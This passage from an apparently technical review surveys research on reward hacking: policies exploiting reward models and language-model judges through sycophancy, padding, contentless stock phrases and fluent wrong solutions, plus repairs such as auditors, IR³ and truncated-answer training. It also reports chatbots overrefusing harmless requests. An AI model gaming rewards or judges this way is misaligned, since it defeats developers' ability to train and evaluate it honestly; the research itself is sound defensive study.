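Adv-RM reduced sycophancy by 20 points, but was only two points better than averaging several reward models. Beigi and colleagues explain that the reward models Adv-RM compares learned the same biases from the same data, so they don't disagree about sycophantic answers. This fits the argument about shared errors but isn't conclusive, because Beigi and colleagues tested Adv-RM as a baseline for their own competing method, and its developers might have tuned it better.

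The last two rows compare two ways of using the same Hacker's discoveries, and the Auditor clearly did better than retraining. Beigi and colleagues say this is because a retrained reward model is a one-time fix that the policy can eventually get around, while the Auditor monitors training continuously. But the Auditor is also frozen while the policy trains, so in principle the policy could learn to get around it too. A more convincing explanation is that the Auditor had access to the reward model's activations and had practised against a Hacker that kept adapting. A fairer test of retraining would repeat it after each new search, as Bukharin and colleagues did.

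The Auditor was also much better at detecting the kinds of exploit it was trained on. An Auditor trained on sycophancy could often recognise excessive length, and vice versa. But when the training or test exploits involved code, it ranked a genuine response above an exploit only 55% to 62% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Exploitation carried over to new kinds of exploit more easily than detection did. Training a Hacker only on code gaming raised its sycophancy from 36.2% to 58.7%, although nothing rewarded it for being sycophantic.

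Beigi and colleagues also say the method may not catch failures that come from the preference data. If people consistently preferred a bad kind of answer, it would look genuine to the Auditor. The method also needs access to the reward model's internals, which an outside developer may not have.

### IR³: finding the fault after training

*IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to repair a chatbot after training has gone wrong. The method needs only responses from the model before and after RLHF, not the original reward model. A new network is given one response from the trained model and four from the starting model, and learns to pick out the trained model's. To do this well, it has to score responses by whatever RLHF taught the chatbot to favour. Its scores had rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.89 with those of the original reward models.

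A sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into a small number of active features, then splits the reconstructed reward into a sum of contributions from those features. The researchers supply examples of reward hacking and flag each feature that adds an unusually large amount to the reward on those examples. For a chatbot that wrote overlong answers, they found 22 such features, including ones for restating a point, adding unnecessary caveats and padding lists. They then trained the chatbot further with a reward that subtracts the flagged features' contributions.

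In a simulation, this raised the gold score from 3.52 to 4.38 and cut the gap between the proxy and gold scores from 1.86 to 0.41. A KL penalty reduced the gap only to 1.42. An overcautious chatbot went from refusing 23.4% of harmless requests to refusing 8.2%, and still refused about as many harmful ones.

The method needs perhaps 100 to 500 labelled examples of the fault, so someone has to notice the problem first. The examples come from real exploitation, so they are more realistic than text damaged by a script. But the repaired chatbot has again been trained on a learned reward, and further optimisation could expose faults in that reward too.

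## Language models as judges: rejecting answers without content

A reward model scores how good a response is. If a question has a known answer, as in mathematics, developers can instead ask a language model whether the response reaches that answer, and use its yes or no as the reward. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that many such judges say yes to responses that contain no answer. They retrained a judge with 20,000 synthetic examples of such responses, and it then accepted almost none of the empty responses they tested. But they did not train a policy against the retrained judge, and the retraining did little for the harder problem of solutions that look right but are wrong.

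### From a verdict to a reward

The judge $J$ reads the question $q$, the known answer $a^*$ and the policy's response $o$. The reward is

$$R=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } J(q,a^*,o)=\text{YES},\\ 0 & \text{if } J(q,a^*,o)=\text{NO},\end{cases}$$

and training continues with REINFORCE or GRPO, as with any other reward.

A program that compares answers by fixed rules needs less computing power than a language model and is harder to fool, but it rejects too many correct answers. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three such programs on the output of a strong reasoning model. Nearly every answer the programs accepted was correct, but on the hardest of four mathematics collections they rejected 12% to 22% of the correct answers, sometimes only because an angle was written as 45° instead of π/4. When a language model rechecked the rejected answers during training,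 the policy's average score on six benchmarks rose from 55.0 to 57.3. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a report on a large open model, gives a similar advantage of 2.0% for judges over rules in science and mathematics.

### A policy that stopped answering

Zhao and colleagues found the fault by accident while training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 30,000 questions, with the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model as the judge. The responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, and the KL divergence from the starting model rose sharply despite a small penalty on it. On 5,000 new questions, 94% of the trained policy's responses were the same short phrase, which announced some reasoning but gave none. The judge marked about 90% of the policy's responses correct.

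This resembles the hotel review that BLEURT scored well against any reference. Zhao and colleagues tested how common the fault was by giving a range of judges ten responses without content. Some were a blank space or a punctuation mark, and others were stock openings to a solution in several languages. The table shows the average percentage of the time that each judge accepted these responses. The first two question sets cover many subjects, and the other three contain school arithmetic, high-school mathematics and competition problems. The last two rows are versions of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that researchers fine-tuned as judges, the second with the repair.

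| Judge | Multi-subject | Natural-Reasoning | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 66.2 | 76.6 | 83.4 | 87.7 | 89.1 | 80.6 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 51.4 | 62.3 | 87.6 | 78.7 | 54.0 | 66.8 |
| GPT-4o | 10.4 | 20.2 | 21.5 | 17.5 | 3.6 | 14.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 9.0 | 15.2 | 12.8 | 22.1 | 3.9 | 12.6 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.7 | 2.6 | 4.7 | 25.6 | 28.2 | 12.4 |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.9 | 4.8 | 17.6 | 6.3 | 0.4 | 6.0 |
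| Qwen2.5 7B, fine-tuned | 0.1 | 5.2 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, fine-tuned and repaired | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

A policy can exploit a judge with a single contentless response that the judge accepts, so the judge's worst case matters more than its average. With the response and question set that produced each judge's highest error rate, Claude 4 Sonnet accepted the response 57.7% of the time and o1 37.3%.

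The usual validation would not have revealed any of this. Zhao and colleagues compared the judges' verdicts with human ones on 500 ordinary responses, using Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ the rate expected by chance. Qwen2.5 72B reached 0.88, which is very good, although it accepted two-thirds of the empty responses. Ordinary responses nearly always contain an answer, so the comparison never tested what the judge does without one. MetricX had the same gap with empty translations.

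Larger judges were not reliably safer. Zhao and colleagues suspect that a large model sometimes solves the question itself and then compares its own solution, rather than the policy's, with the known answer. When they removed the question from the prompt, Qwen2.5 72B's false acceptance rate fell from 87.6% to zero on GSM8K and from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH, which fits this explanation. But Llama 3 70B accepted 89% of empty responses to competition problems, most of which it probably couldn't solve, so there must be other causes. Removing the question also doesn't always help this much. On NaturalReasoning it lowered the rate only from 62.3% to 50.1%, and outside mathematics a judge often needs the question to tell whether two answers mean the same thing.

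Asking the judge to reason first and taking a majority vote over five verdicts didn't reliably help either. This lowered Qwen2.5 72B's average from 66.8% to 50.9% but raised the 7-billion-parameter model's from 12.6% to 40.4%.

Some newer judges still accept answers without content, but fewer kinds of them. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) tested two Qwen models from 2026 with 14 responses of this general kind, including unsupported claims to be correct. One model accepted one of the responses on 84.7% of problems and each of the others on at most 3.2%. The other model accepted each response on at most 1.5% of problems.

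### Truncated answers as negative examples

To repair the fault, Zhao and colleagues started with 160,000 existing training examples, each containing a question, a known answer, a response and a verdict. They sampled 20,000 of the questions and had GPT-4o-mini write a step-by-step solution to each. They kept only the first sentence of each solution, which typically restates the task and introduces a solution without giving one. They labelled these truncated answers NO and added them to the original examples, where they made up 11% of the combined data. None of them matched the ten responses in the test.

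Fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on the combined data gave a judge that accepted 0.1% of the empty responses on average and 2.9% in the worst case. A 32-billion-parameter version did slightly worse, at 0.8% and 5.4%.

Most of the improvement, however, came from the ordinary examples rather than the synthetic truncated answers. Other researchers had already fine-tuned the same 7-billion-parameter model on the 160,000 ordinary examples alone, which cut its average from 12.6% to 1.1%. The truncated answers account for only the last percentage point. The other four sets had almost no errors left to fix, so nearly all of the truncated answers' effect was on NaturalReasoning, where the average fell from 5.2% to 0.7% and the worst case from 11.5% to 2.9%.

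The repair had little effect on ordinary judging. Agreement with GPT-4o's verdicts on 2,500 responses was 0.91 with or without the truncated answers. Agreement with people was 0.91 without the truncated answers and 0.90 with them. On VerifyBench, a public test for judges, accuracy fell from 95.0% to 94.5%, while on the harder version of the test it rose from 82.5% to 84.4%.

Zhao and colleagues also searched a large collection of sentences for new phrases similar to the ones that had worked, and several of these fooled GPT-4o. They report results for the repaired judge only on the original ten phrases, not on the new ones.

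### Why this was easier than wrong numbers

Amrhein and Sennrich added a similar share of synthetic data, about a tenth, to COMET's training data, but this only partly fixed its fault. That fault differs from the language-model judges' fault in several ways that probably matter.

A judge can detect that a response contains no answer by reading only the response. COMET, by contrast, had to compare two plausible numbers to detect a wrong year. The grammar score for image captions, like the judge, needed only the text being scored.

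The label is also nearly certain, because a response that gives no answer can't match the known one. The first sentence of a solution to a very easy question might already contain the answer, which would make the label NO wrong, but this should be rare. By contrast, Amrhein and Sennrich had to guess how many points a rater would take off for a wrong number, and MetricX's labels for missing punctuation were sometimes reversed.

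Finally, the judge gives a yes or no instead of a ranking, so good wording can't offset a missing answer once the judge has learned to reject responses without one. COMET's penalty for a wrong number, by contrast, often failed to outweigh harmless differences in wording.

A fault this simple may not require retraining to fix. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) pairs a language model with a deterministic check. Removing the check raised the reward's acceptance rate for responses with no final answer to 15.1%, but barely changed its accuracy on ordinary responses.

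### Training policies against repaired judges

Zhao and colleagues describe the repaired judge as safe to use in training, but they didn't repeat the training run that had collapsed. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of faulty rewards published up to September 2026 and still lists this repair as tested only offline.

The closest test Gupta and Joshi found used a different judge. In an experiment led by Li, policies trained against the unrepaired judge collapsed in five of ten runs on MATH, mostly into empty outputs. The researchers searched for inputs that the judge wrongly accepted, fine-tuned it to reject them and trained new policies. The average number of false positives per run fell from 655 to 42, and the repair prevented all eight collapses seen across two datasets. But when the researchers searched again, they found new inputs that the repaired judges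 accepted 8.75% to 31% of the time. Gupta and Joshi also point out that the result comes from a single pairing of policy and judge.

Whether a remaining false-positive rate of this size is dangerous depends on the policy. Under GRPO, an empty response gains only if the judge accepts it more often than the policy's other responses to the same question. If $f$ is the rate at which the judge accepts the exploit and $q$ its acceptance rate for the policy's responses in general, Lyu and colleagues show that the exploit's expected advantage is proportional to

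$$\frac{f-q}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}.$$

On NaturalReasoning, the fine-tuned but unrepaired judge accepts the most successful empty response 11.5% of the time. A policy would score better on average with that response if the judge accepted fewer than 11.5% of the policy's ordinary attempts. With the repaired judge, the worst-case threshold drops to 2.9%. The truncated answers may therefore matter most when the questions are very hard for the policy. However, these rates are averages, and a policy could learn to use the exploit only on the questions where it works.

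The policy also has to produce the exploit often enough for training to reinforce it. Lyu and colleagues define a pattern's exposure as the expected number of rewarded instances per training step, $N\,p\,f$, where $N$ is the number of responses, $p$ is the share that show the pattern, and $f$ is the judge's false-positive rate on those responses. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy in 36 runs against seven judges. In all 12 runs where the policy began to exploit the judge, it started with the pattern that had the highest exposure. That pattern also had the highest false-positive rate in only six of those runs. A developer who fixes the pattern with the highest false-positive rate may therefore miss the one the policy would exploit.

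They then repeated four runs with a rule blocking one pattern, and the policy exploited the judge in all four. In two runs, the rule blocked the pattern the policy had originally exploited, but the policy switched to another after delays of only 10 and 20 steps. Retraining should do better than such a rule if it teaches the judge to reject a whole class of responses. The exploits were also partly artificial, because the policy almost never produced them unaided and Lyu and colleagues had to plant them in its earlier fine-tuning.

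The number of errors a repair removes is a poor predictor of how much the repair helps. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) compared repairs that removed the same number of a verifier's errors, and the policies trained afterwards differed by up to 38 points in true accuracy.

Some repairs have held up in further training. In *Gaia2* (2026), an agent learned to put increasingly complex code into its actions, which caused the judge to accept them wrongly. Adding a check on style stopped this in follow-up runs.

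### Fine-tuning can also make a judge easier to exploit

Ordinary fine-tuning accounted for most of the improvement in Zhao and colleagues' judge, but it made Huang and colleagues' judge easier to exploit. They fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter judge on about 20,000 examples of correct judging, which raised its precision on difficult answers from 68% to 73% and its recall from 49% to 62%. After about 450 training iterations, however, the policy began producing single symbols and long stretches of gibberish, which the judge accepted. The reward rose sharply while the true success rate, as GPT-4o measured it, fell. The same judge without fine-tuning was less accurate, but the policy never exploited it. Lyu and colleagues later compared the two judges using identical starting policies and again found the fine-tuned one easier to exploit. On hard questions, the policy exploited the fine-tuned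 judge in all three runs and the original judge in one.

One likely reason for the difference is that Huang and colleagues' judge writes out its reasoning before the verdict, and a misleading response can steer that reasoning. Zhao and colleagues' judge outputs only YES or NO, as does xVerify, a family of judges trained for this task. When Huang and colleagues trained a policy with the 3-billion-parameter xVerify, the reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout, and none of Lyu and colleagues' runs against the smallest version led to exploitation. But a judge that gives only a verdict also needs suitable training, since Qwen2.5 72B accepted two-thirds of the empty responses even though it too answered only yes or no.

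### Solutions that look right but are wrong

Truncated answers contain no wrong solutions, so there is little reason to expect them to help a judge detect one. The VerifyBench results support this. On the harder version, which consists of real responses, the repaired judge still misjudged almost one in six. Zhao and colleagues don't report how many of these were wrong answers it accepted. In *SLMJury* (2026), which tested small language models as judges, roughly 60% to 65% of the best judges' errors were wrong answers they accepted.

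Policies can learn to exploit this weakness too, at least when the judge isn't given the known answer. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small policies on school arithmetic against a range of judges that were given only the question and the solution. The judges accepted a growing share of the answers, but average accuracy on new problems did not rise by more than four points in any of the 12 pairings. With one 3-billion-parameter judge, acceptance of the smaller policy's answers rose from 57% to 91% while the share that were correct fell from 33% to 25%.

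The accepted answers were fluent and complete. In one, every step was right until the last, which added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31. As a control, Wang rewarded the policies for answers that were actually correct. The larger policy then improved by 5.4 points, so the judge had caused its earlier lack of progress. The smaller policy showed no clear gain even with this reward.

Giving the judge the known answer would probably help more here than any number of truncated solutions, because the judge should then reject 31 when the answer is 41. For tasks without a single correct answer, such as essays and medical advice, developers often use a rubric instead, a list of criteria that the judge checks one by one. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that a more accurate judge reduced exploitation but didn't eliminate it. Throughout training, a panel of other models still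 rejected some of the criteria that the judge newly credited.

Prompting judges to be cautious has had mixed results. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) told judges of answers about images to decide conservatively. On average, they rejected more wrong answers, but the effect varied so much between judges that each one would need to be tested separately.

Stricter judging can also lead models to withhold answers they know. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) raised the threshold at which judges without a known answer accept a response. With one judge, this cut wrong answers from 31% to 2% for one policy and from 18% to 0.4% for another. But at a strict setting, the trained models withheld 20 to 44 answers they knew per 100 new questions. Zhao and colleagues had no comparable problem with truncated answers in ordinary judging, because a correct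 response hardly ever looks like a sentence with no answer in it, whereas a wrong solution can look almost exactly like a correct one.
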